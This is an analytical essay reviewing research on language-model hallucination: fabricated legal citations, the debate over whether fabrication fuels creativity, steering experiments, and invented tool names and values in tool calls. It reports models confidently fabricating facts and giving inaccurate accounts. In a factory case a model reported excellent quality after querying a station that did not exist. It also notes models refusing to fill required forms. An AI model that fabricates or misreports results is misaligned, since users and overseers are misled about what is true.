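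A citation is persuasive partly because it suggests that someone has already looked up the evidence. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes the same problem in health information. When researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, yet a neatly formatted list gives a lay reader little reason to doubt the text above it. An invented precedent may also fit the argument better than any real case, because the model writes it to suit that argument.

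Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin had logged 117 a little over halfway through the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. AI use in law seems to have grown over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use in filings also grew, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented material has fallen faster than the number of cases.

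With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and recent totals may rise as he learns of more decisions. He nevertheless concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem, because there are not many cases "all things considered". There are probably few compared with the number of documents that courts receive, but this suggests only that the harm is rare and gives no reason to think that an invented case ever helps its reader.

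A fake citation often harms the person who files it. In *Gonen v. Ashkenazi*, a Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim after a lawyer cited an invented case. Most people involved in such decisions represent themselves, according to Hicks, and they may have no easy way to check a citation. Judges also complained to Bloomberg Government that fake citations distract from the merits of cases, and opposing lawyers have to spend time searching for decisions that do not exist.

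Experienced readers also make this mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 article in *The Guardian*, which reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Readers who would never trust a chatbot may still believe its false claims after a reputable source repeats them. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California court declined to punish a lawyer who had cited a nonexistent case, because the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law, an established legal research service.

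### Whether a wrong answer prompts checking

A defender of hallucination could reply that these studies stop too early. A vivid wrong answer may start a discussion or prompt the reader to look something up, which could teach them more than "I don't know" would have. A specific claim also gives other people something to check. In *Garner v. Kadince*, the opposing side could search for *Royer v. Nelson* because the petition cited it.

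The example supports only part of the reply. The opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look for mistakes, and they discovered that the case did not exist. They learned nothing about the law that they couldn't have learned from an honest petition. The reply succeeds only if false answers make ordinary readers check more often, and the readers who check gain enough to outweigh the harm to those who don't.

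Liao and Sundar's experiment shows that checking helps. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button to verify the answer, which was optional for some and compulsory for the rest, and a further group had no verification option. Nearly half of those with a choice verified the answer. People who verified were less likely to accept false claims. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the icon alone did not lower it.

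However, the button, rather than anything in the chatbot's answer, prompted people to check. People who choose to click it may also be more sceptical to begin with. Because every participant received false information, the experiment cannot show whether checking helps people distinguish true answers from false ones or simply makes them trust the chatbot less.

Yazan and colleagues found that whether people verify an answer depends mainly on the person. Some participants always checked and others never did, and people continued to rely on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. If this is typical, a false answer will mislead the people who never check. Those who always check would also have checked a true answer, or a guess marked as a guess, so they don't need a false answer to make them curious. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were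 more accurate. This supports encouraging people to check, but it doesn't justify giving them more false answers.

A false answer is also most likely to prompt checking when it is least likely to deceive anyone. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants doubted the obvious fabrications, so answers like these could plausibly lead someone to investigate, though the dislikes suggest that people can also simply dismiss them. The subtle fabrications needed checking more, but readers had less reason to suspect them.

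A direct test would give some readers a confident false answer, others the same answer marked as a guess, and the rest "I don't know". Researchers could then count how many in each group looked for the truth and test what they knew a week later. The reply would succeed only if readers given the confident version learned the most. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison. The findings on warmth and conversational style suggest that readers are often less inclined to question an error when it is stated in a confident, friendly way.

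### Which effect is a communicative function

Neither credibility nor persuasion is itself a benefit to the reader, since both help only when the answer is right.

Satisfaction has a stronger claim to count as a benefit. People talk for company and amusement as well as for information, and someone chatting about *The Lord of the Rings* may want little more than an enjoyable conversation. A reply that provides one benefits its reader. In most of the experiments, though, people liked the chatbot's style, which a truthful chatbot can share. The main exception is the conspiracy study, in which people preferred the model that made their beliefs less accurate.

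An answer to a factual question is meant to give the person asking a correct belief. This is why Grice's maxim of quality matters to the listener and not only to the speaker's reputation. A false answer can help the reader reach a correct belief only if they check it, and presenting it as fact gives them a reason not to. The same answer marked as a guess would also give them something to check, without discouraging them from doing so.

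## Whether creativity depends on fabrication

Some people defend hallucination as a source of creativity, because someone who asks for a new idea wants something that no reference work contains yet. The best-known of them is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In September 2023, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce asked him about the technical difficulty of hallucinations. Altman replied that much of the value of these systems is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate" (TechCentral.ie, 2023).

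In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an edited transcript from Salesforce, Altman says much of a language model's power lies in coming up with new ideas, because people who only want to look something up already have good databases. He says a developer could train a model never to say anything it was not completely sure of, but it would lose the "magic" that people like.

Altman is probably right that such a model would propose few ideas. But he leaves out a model that offers an uncertain idea and labels it as uncertain. He seems to want something similar, since he says models should be "creative when you want and factual when you want". He also describes intelligence as coming up with novel ideas and testing them with a feedback loop.

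Oliver Bown, who studies creativity and computing at the University of New South Wales, replied that people are good at being creative without getting their facts wrong. In *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, he describes creative work as a search in which one process generates possibilities and another evaluates them. People in a brainstorming session put off evaluating ideas so they don't reject a promising one too soon, but they don't come to believe every suggestion.

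Bown also asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing. The model added the title of a different paper, "Evolution by Any Other Name?". Joining two phrases like this might help someone name a new paper, but Bown wanted a reference to an existing one.

His objection shows that creativity and accuracy can go together in people. Whether they can in language models is an empirical question, and Altman's defence could rest on any of three claims:

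- **Co-occurrence:** creative outputs and false outputs tend to appear together.
- **Shared machinery:** the same internal parts of a model produce both.
- **Trade-off:** anything that reduces hallucination must also reduce creativity.

Only the trade-off would give developers a reason to tolerate hallucination, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. People use the same muscles to speak and sing, for example, but can stop singing and keep talking.

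### Whether creative and false outputs occur together

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 79 models 80 tasks and scored the same answers for both imagination and hallucination. The tasks included solving a practical problem with a fixed set of tools and writing a story consistent with a sheet of facts. A workable repair using the listed tools counted as imagination, and an invented programming function counted as hallucination.

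Tang and colleagues, who call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under three scoring methods, which gave 189 correlations. Of the 23 that passed all their statistical tests, 22 were negative, so the more imaginative models generally hallucinated less. The same pattern appeared within individual tasks, with a median correlation of −0.63 across the 55 tasks where scores varied enough to compare.

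That conclusion is too strong. Two of the three scoring methods count novelty only if the prompt supports it, so an unsupported invention can lower the imagination score while raising the hallucination score. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by also scoring novelty without that condition and by adjusting for measurements that fed into both scores. But the correlations still compare different models, so they cannot show what would happen if a developer made one model more inventive.

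Creativity and fabrication can rise together within a single model. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, asked five models for scientific inventions at temperatures of 0.4 and 1.0. At the higher temperature, the share of GPT-4o's answers rated highly original, valuable and reasonably feasible rose from 7.1% to 9.6%, and the share rated defective rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. Both shares also rose for the other four models. This is unsurprising, because a higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common, whether they are good or bad.

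### Whether they share internal machinery

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, changed the inside of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect on both stories and facts. They treated each attention head, which moves information between tokens, as one component. They also divided each MLP block, which processes the information at each token, into four components. Their first experiment had four steps:

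1. **Score the stories.** The models wrote stories of up to five sentences from three cue words while avoiding the obvious plot. With "petrol, diesel, pump", for instance, the story could not be about filling up a vehicle. An automatic "surprise" score measured how much the meaning shifted from one sentence to the next. In a second test, GPT-4 judged stories that had to satisfy many constraints.
2. **Average out one component.** The researchers replaced a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts, so that it no longer responded to the text at hand. This is called mean ablation.
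3. **Rank the components.** They repeated this for every component, ranked the components by how much creativity fell on each test, and took the ten with the best average rank.
4. **Test the facts.** They averaged out these components one at a time while the model answered questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They then compared the changes in accuracy with those from 200 randomly chosen components.

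For several of the ten components, removal improved accuracy on both sets of questions far more than removing random components did. It barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text or how long their answers were, so general damage or shorter answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

Averaging out one attention head changed Llama's answer about the location of the solar system's largest volcano from Venus to Mars, which is correct. This adds no facts about volcanoes, so the model must already have contained some information about the right answer. Corrected errors like this one therefore resemble what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, not gaps in knowledge. The experiment does not show that creative components make a model invent a birthday when it never learned the real one.

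Some corrections change an answer's format more than its truth. When asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, Qwen first answered "1645", which is the right year. After the change, it answered "1640s". The scoring accepted only the second answer because it required an exact match with a listed answer.

Glazer and colleagues also report results only for those of the ten components that beat the random control. If some components mattered for stories but made no clear difference to factual accuracy, that would be evidence that creativity and hallucination are partly separate.

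In a second experiment, they steered the models. They had each model write stories from 50 sets of cue words, once with the creative instruction and once with a request for a straightforward story. The average difference in internal activity between the two gave a "creativity direction", v. While the model answered, they added a multiple of it to the model's internal state h at every new token:

h → h + αv.

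A positive α pushes the model toward creative writing, and a negative α pushes it away. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA and the surprise score for stories.

| α | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
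| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering fully away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen, while steering toward it lowered accuracy by 6.2 and 11.2 points. But at α = +1, Qwen lost 7.5 points of accuracy without its stories becoming more surprising, whereas at α = −1 it gained 4.5 points and surprise fell by about 9%.

Glazer and colleagues then built a "hallucination direction" from the difference between wrong and correct answers to 500 trivia questions. They compared it with the creativity direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they used the direction from negative to positive sentiment in film reviews. Its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.07 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, and its similarity to the hallucination direction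 was −0.13 in Llama and −0.39 in Qwen. Sentiment is therefore not a neutral control in Qwen, but it cannot explain the close match in Llama.

One possible explanation is that both directions lead away from the most predictable continuation. The creative instruction was to avoid the obvious plot, and a model is more likely to get a trivia question wrong when no answer stands out. Moving away from the obvious improves a story about petrol but harms an answer about volcanoes. The two directions would then share a mechanism, but one that makes text unpredictable, not necessarily false.

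These experiments are good evidence of some overlap in two fairly small models. They cover only short answers, and the scoring treated "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues switched off features linked to storytelling and got mixed results on whether this affected false answers.

### Whether reducing one must reduce the other

Peiqi Sui, the first author of the paper on narrativity, has since argued that there is a trade-off between factuality and creative writing. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 open models the beginnings of professional short stories, including fiction from *The New Yorker*. Each model wrote the next sentence, and Sui compared the probabilities it assigned to its own sentence and to the writer's. By one common measure, the writers' sentences were typically two to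 four times as surprising. The gap was larger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Sui attributes this to developers steering models away from uncertainty to keep them factual, which also removes the ambiguity that literature needs.

A model's own writing is usually more predictable to it than someone else's, but Sui relied mainly on measures that correct for this and still found a gap. The explanation is less certain than the gap, because instruction training also teaches models to be helpful, to follow a format and to write what raters prefer, and any of these could make stories duller. Also, a surprising sentence in a short story is not a hallucination. Sui calls for training that distinguishes destructive hallucination from constructive ambiguity, and does not ask developers to accept false answers.

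Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested the trade-off more directly. They expected methods for reducing hallucination to make models less creative, and tried three:

- **Chain of Verification:** the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and then revises the draft.
- **DoLa:** the software compares the model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer and favours tokens that became more likely in between.
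- **Retrieval:** the software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The models solved programming problems that banned more and more techniques, and revised stories to meet up to 39 constraints. Banerjee and colleagues focused on divergent creativity, the variety of ideas. For programs, they measured the share of techniques that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions, and for stories, how rarely word sequences repeated. The table shows changes relative to the same model without the method.

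| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Llama 1B: up to +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B: +2% to +4%; Mistral 7B: −3% to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B: +5% to +8%; Mistral 7B: about +2% |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | Llama 1B: about −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral 7B: −3% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no clear pattern | Not tested |

Convergent creativity, which requires a solution to be correct or a story to be coherent and meet its constraints, hardly changed with any method.

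Chain of Verification, a method designed to reduce false answers, made the output more varied, which is evidence against a necessary trade-off between reducing false answers and producing varied output. But Banerjee and colleagues did not report how much each method reduced hallucination in these tasks. Their measures of variety are also crude, because they count an unusual technique even if the program does not work. Chain of Verification also makes the model work on its answer a second time, which could increase variety whether or not it removes errors.

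DoLa's small losses fit Glazer and colleagues' finding of shared mechanisms. DoLa subtracts predictions from early layers, which Banerjee and colleagues found were better than later ones at predicting whether an answer would be creative. When they strengthened the layers most closely linked to creativity and weakened those least closely linked, they increased variety without harming convergent creativity. They did not test whether this made factual answers worse.

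Glazer and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination by targeting creativity-linked components will also reduce creativity somewhat. This is plausible if the change is permanent, but a developer could apply it only when the user asks a factual question. Steering already allows this, because the software can use a negative α for trivia and no steering for a story. Glazer and colleagues also suggest designs that separate the two modes. A developer would want to find components whose removal improves accuracy without affecting stories, but they did not look for these and began their search with the components that mattered most for stories.

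### Whether "intelligent hallucinations" are hallucinations

Yang and colleagues propose keeping some hallucinations and removing others. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, contains 100 open-ended tasks from ten scientific fields, such as designing a transport system that uses quantum levitation. Six models each answered every task ten times, in at most 70 tokens. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value, and marked whether it contained a hallucination.

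An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contains factual errors or contradictions, violates scientific principles, or fails to address the task. Answers that meet neither definition are uncategorized.

The definition of an intelligent hallucination does not require anything in the answer to be false. One example is a proposal for stretchable energy-storage devices woven into clothing. A reviewer considered the materials feasible but thought the promised storage density and charging speed were not yet realistic. Since the task had asked for a novel idea, a reader would take the answer as a proposal, not a report of something that exists, so it is not a hallucination in the sense used here. A false statement that a laboratory had already built the device would be a hallucination,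 and it would make the proposal worse.

Some of the defective examples aren't hallucinations either. One answer to the levitation task recommended working with local governments on planning and regulation. This was useless as a vehicle design, but it contained no obvious falsehood.

HIC-Bench is more informative as a test of how instructions affect good and bad ideas. The strict prompt required answers to be feasible, novel, valuable and logically rigorous, while the relaxed prompt dropped feasibility and rigour. With the relaxed prompt, all six models produced more "intelligent" answers and fewer "defective" ones. For GPT-4o, the intelligent share rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and the defective share fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. For DeepSeek-R1, the intelligent share rose from 52.6% to 71.1% and the defective share fell from 1.2% to 0.3%.

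A fixed trade-off would produce the opposite result, and temperature had a different effect in the same benchmark. However, the relaxed prompt still told the model to avoid unsupported speculation, so it did not invite fabrication. The ideas also became slightly less feasible, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among both the judges and the models being judged. Human reviewers checked 600 of the answers about artificial intelligence and mostly agreed with the automatic labels.

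### Generating ideas and then checking them

If a model produces many speculative ideas, someone has to find the good ones. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models generate 32,400 new scientific concepts in three technical fields. The concepts went beyond what current evidence could verify, and the researchers classed 4.7% of them as "creative synthesis", as distinct from groundless fabrication. At that rate, a scientist would have to read about 21 concepts, on average, to find one in this category, and it might still be wrong.

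In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) tested whether a group of models could do the sorting. One model proposes ideas, a second criticises them using web search, and a third condenses the criticism into instructions for the next attempt. After eight rounds, a final model extracts and rates the hypotheses. The tasks were to find new ways to remove salt from seawater and to end parliamentary deadlock.

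Rodríguez Álvarez, a secondary-school student in Spain, ran the full system, versions of it with a part missing, and two simpler set-ups, one in which a model answered directly and one in which it revised its own answer. Each set-up ran 30 times. In the table, "valid" means specific, feasible, logically possible and not a duplicate.

| Set-up | Rated feasible | Valid | Valid and highly novel |
|---|---|---|---|
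| Direct answer | 68% | 41% | 14% |
| Model revises its own answer | 95% | 66% | 66% |
| Full system without web search | 94% | 41% | 41% |
| Full system | 94% | 44% | 44% |

Answering directly produced the fewest valid and novel ideas. One direct answer to the desalination task was to pump seawater with electric and magnetic fields, which would move the water without removing the salt. The full system proposed mixing in cyclopentane, which combines with water at 7°C to form ice-like crystals that exclude the salt.

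But a model revising its own work did better than the full system on validity, with far fewer model calls. The novelty scoring should have favoured the full system, because it measured each idea's distance from the ideas of the two simpler set-ups. Only the simpler set-ups therefore had their ideas compared with similar ones from the same source.

The numbers are weak evidence of scientific value. The experiment covered only two problems, and no one built a desalination device. A language model judged feasibility, and software judged specificity partly by looking for words associated with mechanisms and tests. The experiment varied the amount of checking, not the amount of fabrication, so it cannot show that hallucination contributed anything. Rodríguez Álvarez accepts this and concludes that speculation becomes useful only when it is critiqued and evaluated. *Crossing the Chasm from LLM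 Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction* (Galitsky, 2026) similarly recommends using symbolic reasoning to control hallucinations instead of trying to eliminate them.

A program can be a much better judge than a language model when the problem allows exact scoring. The standard example is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). One of its problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid, with three possible values in each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. The card game Set corresponds to the four-dimensional case, and the largest collection of cards without a valid "set" has 20 cards.

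FunSearch repeatedly gave the language model some of the better programs found so far, and the model wrote a new one. The software ran each new program, discarded it if it failed or broke the rules, and otherwise recorded the size of the cap set it built. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. Anyone can check the result by testing the points, without trusting the model that wrote the program.

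Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *AlphaEvolve*, which can change whole programs instead of a single function. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about three-quarters and improved on it for about a fifth.

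Most of the programs such a system generates are useless, but they are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense, because each is a candidate that no user receives as an answer until it has passed the test.

### Hallucinated proteins

Defenders of hallucination also cite protein design, where the word has a different meaning. Yang and colleagues attribute "hallucinated" proteins to language models, but they cite *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues, 2021), which used a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

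They started with random sequences, for which the network predicted only a blurred shape. They then changed one amino acid at a time, generally keeping changes that made the predicted shape sharper, until the network predicted a well-defined structure. The name comes from earlier experiments in which researchers altered images until an image-recognition network detected objects in them. In both cases, people deliberately search for an input that produces a strong response, and nobody presents an invented fact to a reader.

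Anishchenko and colleagues then tested 129 of the designs in the laboratory by making genes for the proteins and putting them into bacteria. Twenty-seven yielded well-behaved proteins whose measurements fitted the predicted structures. The researchers determined the detailed shapes of three, which closely matched the designs. A new protein that folds as predicted is a successful prediction, so its value does not come from error. The laboratory work mattered because the researchers could not tell from the network's confidence alone which designs would succeed.

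### Fabrication or filter

A checker cannot discover anything if the generator only repeats what people already know, so some of the value must come from the generator. But the generator contributes novelty. FunSearch needed programs that nobody had written, and programs that broke the rules did not help.

A generator that produces fewer false candidates saves work, so false candidates are not valuable in themselves. Raising the share of good candidates from 5% to 20% cuts the average number a checker must examine to find a good one from 20 to 5. This matters little when a computer can test a program in seconds, but a great deal when each test requires making a protein. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger language models than FunSearch, needs thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch used millions.

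A flawed idea can still lead to a good one. FunSearch keeps several separate groups of programs so that the search does not settle too early on one approach, and a mediocre program in one group may lead to a better one later. Brainstorming has a similar rule against early judgement. In both cases, a flawed idea can help without anyone mistaking it for a fact, because FunSearch records each program's score and people in a brainstorming session know that they are hearing suggestions.

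Fabrication is also a less reliable source of novelty than it appears. In an experiment in *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, 2025), language models answered each other's questions about made-up concepts, in physics for example, with remarkable consistency. If different models invent similar things, asking several of them for wild ideas may produce less variety than a user expects.

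## Invented tool names and values in tool calls

Software often runs a model's tool call without testing it first, and the call may query a database, send an email or book a flight. A search system like FunSearch can discard thousands of useless candidates because it tests each one before anyone relies on it.

### One call from request to result

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 someone asks an assistant, "Will it rain in Bergen tomorrow?" A model cannot know this from its training, so the developer connects it to a forecasting service. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a guide for developers from the company that makes Claude, and OpenAI's *function calling* describe the same basic sequence:

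1. The application sends the model the question and a definition of each available tool. The definition includes the schema:

```json
{"name": "get_forecast",
 "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city on a given date.",
 "input_schema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "city": {"type": "string"},
     "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}},
   "required": ["city", "date"],
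   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

2. The model writes a call:

```json
{"name": "get_forecast",
 "arguments": {"city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-12-06"}}
```

3. The application runs the function, which asks the forecasting service.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, for instance `{"forecast": "rain", "high_celsius": 7}`.
5. The model writes an answer for the user.

The model writes the tool call in step 2 the same way it writes a sentence, so it can invent a tool name or value as easily as it can invent a fact in an answer.

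### Four faults in the same call

The call about Bergen can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Fault | Example | Does it fit the schema? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not exist | `{"name": "weather_lookup", "arguments": {"city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-12-06"}}` | No |
| The tool exists but is the wrong one | `{"name": "get_past_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-12-06"}}` | Yes, if that tool takes the same arguments |
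| The argument name is invented | `{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"town": "Bergen", "date": "2026-12-06"}}` | No |
| The value is invented | `{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-12-06"}}`, when the user asked only "Will it rain tomorrow?" | Yes |

A schema check compares the finished call with the tool definitions and rejects a call that does not fit. Constrained decoding rules out any next token that would break the schema while the model is writing the call. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, turning this setting on means that the tool name always comes from the list of defined tools and the arguments always match the schema. OpenAI offers a similar setting for arguments. Schema checks and constrained decoding both block calls that use nonexistent tools or invented argument names.

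Neither method can detect the invented city, because that call is identical to the correct one. Only the user's request shows whether the model made up "Bergen". Anthropic gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as a numeral. Without strict mode, the model might write "two", which would break the program. With strict mode, the program always receives a number, but if the user never said how many people were travelling, an invented 2 looks the same as a correct one.

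A visible error at least gives the model a chance to recover, though the model may still fail. In an example from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a user wants page 5 of the threads on a message board. The model invents an argument called "page_size", and the tool returns an error. The model then tries two other tools, fails to get the list and tells the user that the list is unavailable at the moment.

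*ToolRLA* (2026) describes a more helpful error message. When the model names an unknown tool, the software returns a list of the valid ones, and the model was trained on examples of this recovery. The developers also listed every valid tool in the prompt. Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1%, but the model also went through reinforcement learning in between, so we cannot tell how much the error messages contributed.

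In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) describe another fault, "tool bypass", in which the model writes an output itself instead of calling the tool. A schema check cannot catch this either, because there is no call to check.

### A factory station that did not exist

An invented value does the most harm when the tool returns something that looks like a normal answer. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes such a case from the development of a factory analytics system at Siemens. When someone asked for defect trends at the bonding station, the model, Qwen3-32B, called a tool that searched the database for a station named "BOND-1". The station's real identifier was S4, because it was the fourth of six on the line.

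The search found no rows. The model took this to mean that the station had recorded no defects and reported that its quality was excellent, but the bonding station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. The tool returned the same empty result whether a station had no defects or did not exist.

Chethan then ran a controlled test with simulated data from six industries, including aerospace, pharmaceuticals and food. For each industry, the model answered 12 ordinary questions, one for each tool. When the identifier field accepted any text, the model invented identifiers in 31 of the 72 calls (43%), such as "TABLET-PRESS-1" and "CNC-BAY-A". When the field accepted only identifiers from the relevant plant, the model invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

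The 43% measures how often a model guesses when the tool definition does not list the valid identifiers. Nothing in the words "bonding station" points to S4, so the model could not infer the identifier, just as it could not infer an unfamiliar person's birthday. It could have asked the user. The paper is also unclear about the other calls. In the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results and four caused database errors, but the results table lists the 27 empty results as a separate group with valid queries. Only 14 of the 72 calls counted as correct, and three of those used a value that belonged to a different industry's plant.

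Chethan's remedy is an "ontology", here a structured description of the plant that lists its stations, products and fault codes and how they relate. Every tool call passes through three operations:

- **Resolve:** the software looks up the identifier. If it does not exist, the software blocks the query and returns the valid options. A call with "BOND-1" gets back S1 to S6, and the model tries again with S4.
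- **Contextualize:** the software adds what the plant knows about S4, such as its possible faults and the regulations that apply, and uses this to build the query.
- **Annotate:** the result carries that context and the version of the ontology, so that anyone using it can see where it came from.

The test compared this whole system with no constraint at all. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of allowed values would probably have removed most of the invented identifiers. But a list alone guarantees only that the station exists. A model that chose S3, the riveting station, would get a real report about the wrong machine. The added descriptions help prevent this by telling the model which station does the bonding.

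### Why renaming a tool causes errors

A list of valid options helps only if the model reads it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by renaming tools, using about 1,000 requests from two collections of tool-use tasks. Each request came with up to ten tools, one of which was correct. For one request about a past exchange rate, they renamed the correct tool from "currency_conversion.get_rate" to "fx_historical_lookup" but left its description unchanged, so a model that read the description could still find the tool.

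| Model | Wrong tool, standard name | Wrong tool, after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% |

The errors include calls to tools that do not exist and calls to existing tools that do not fit the request. Constrained decoding would prevent calls to nonexistent tools but might turn some of them into calls to the wrong tool. The four models also ran without the extended reasoning that many products use, which might have helped them find the right description. Qi and colleagues chose new names that shared no content words with the old ones, and many real tools have clearer names than "geo_obs_historical", their new name for a weather tool.

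They attribute the errors to learned preferences. To measure these, they removed the list of tools and gave a model the same request ten times. Across six open models, the most common tool name appeared in 61% to 78% of the answers on average. The models had evidently learned what a weather or currency tool is usually called, much as they learn what usually follows "was born on".

A preference does no harm when the real tool has the expected name. In that case, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly about 5% to 6% of the time, however strong its preference. When Qi and colleagues replaced the preferred tool with an equivalent one under a different name, the error rate was 18% for the fifth of requests with the weakest preferences and 79% for the fifth with the strongest. An unfamiliar name alone would not obviously make errors rise so steeply with preference strength, so this is good evidence for their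 explanation.

Learned preferences explain tool choices and argument names much better than they explain values. Preference strength correlated with error rate at 0.58 to 0.72 for tools and 0.50 to 0.64 for argument names, but only 0.30 to 0.38 for values. This makes sense, because many programmers use the name "city" for the same kind of field, but the right city differs from user to user.

The same account explains why earlier remedies disappointed. Qi and colleagues tested three methods that retrain the model (Relign, PALADIN and Gorilla) and two that adjust its internal activity while it runs (LinSteer and PRISMS). On two small models, the five methods lowered errors by an average of 8.0 percentage points with the standard tool definitions, for which their developers had tuned them. But they raised errors by an average of 2.7 points across five altered settings, which included new names,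 new descriptions and added decoys. With Llama, Gorilla cut wrong choices from 22.7% to 13.2% under the standard names but raised them from 50.4% to 58.9% after renaming.

Much of the improvement therefore came from strengthening the model's preference for the usual names. Qi and colleagues repeated the measurement without a tool list and found that all five methods had strengthened this preference. The methods that strengthened it most also raised average errors most. About 80% of the requests that a method corrected under standard names produced a new error in at least one other setting. PRISMS did the least damage, and its effect on average errors was too small to distinguish from zero.

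LinSteer adds a fixed direction to the model's internal state. To test the cause directly, Qi and colleagues split that direction into a part that strengthened learned preferences and a remainder. When they added only the remainder, Llama kept 4.7 of the 7.6 points it had gained under standard names, and its average error across all six settings fell by 0.5 points, instead of rising by 0.7 as it had with the full direction. The experiment covers only one method and one model, but it shows that a remedy can reduce errors without strengthening preferences.

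Their own method, EscapeGuard, tries to detect when a preference conflicts with the available tools and increases the model's attention to the tool definitions. It reduced Llama's errors after renaming from 50.4% to 8.6%. It helped less when no available tool was suitable, reducing the share of cases in which Llama made a call anyway from 41.3% to 29.6%. It hardly changed the rate of errors under valid argument names, which are mostly wrong values. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers who can only use a model through a company's interface cannot add it.

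### When a form demands an answer

Some schemas can't be completed without inventing values. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models a social media post with its number of likes and replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. Those numbers weren't enough to answer the question. Only the answer format varied. The three formats were ordinary prose, a JSON form that let the model enter "insufficient_evidence" or leave a field empty, and a form that required a mood, a list of themes and a representative quotation.

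| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | With a way to leave fields open | With every field required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that a form can cause fabrication, because it almost always admitted ignorance in prose. A test of its honesty in conversation would have missed the problem. Haiku's 0% and Opus's 13% are low mostly because these models refused to fill in the form, Haiku every time and Opus in 39 of 53 trials. A program expecting JSON would fail on a refusal, which is inconvenient but easier to notice than an invented value.

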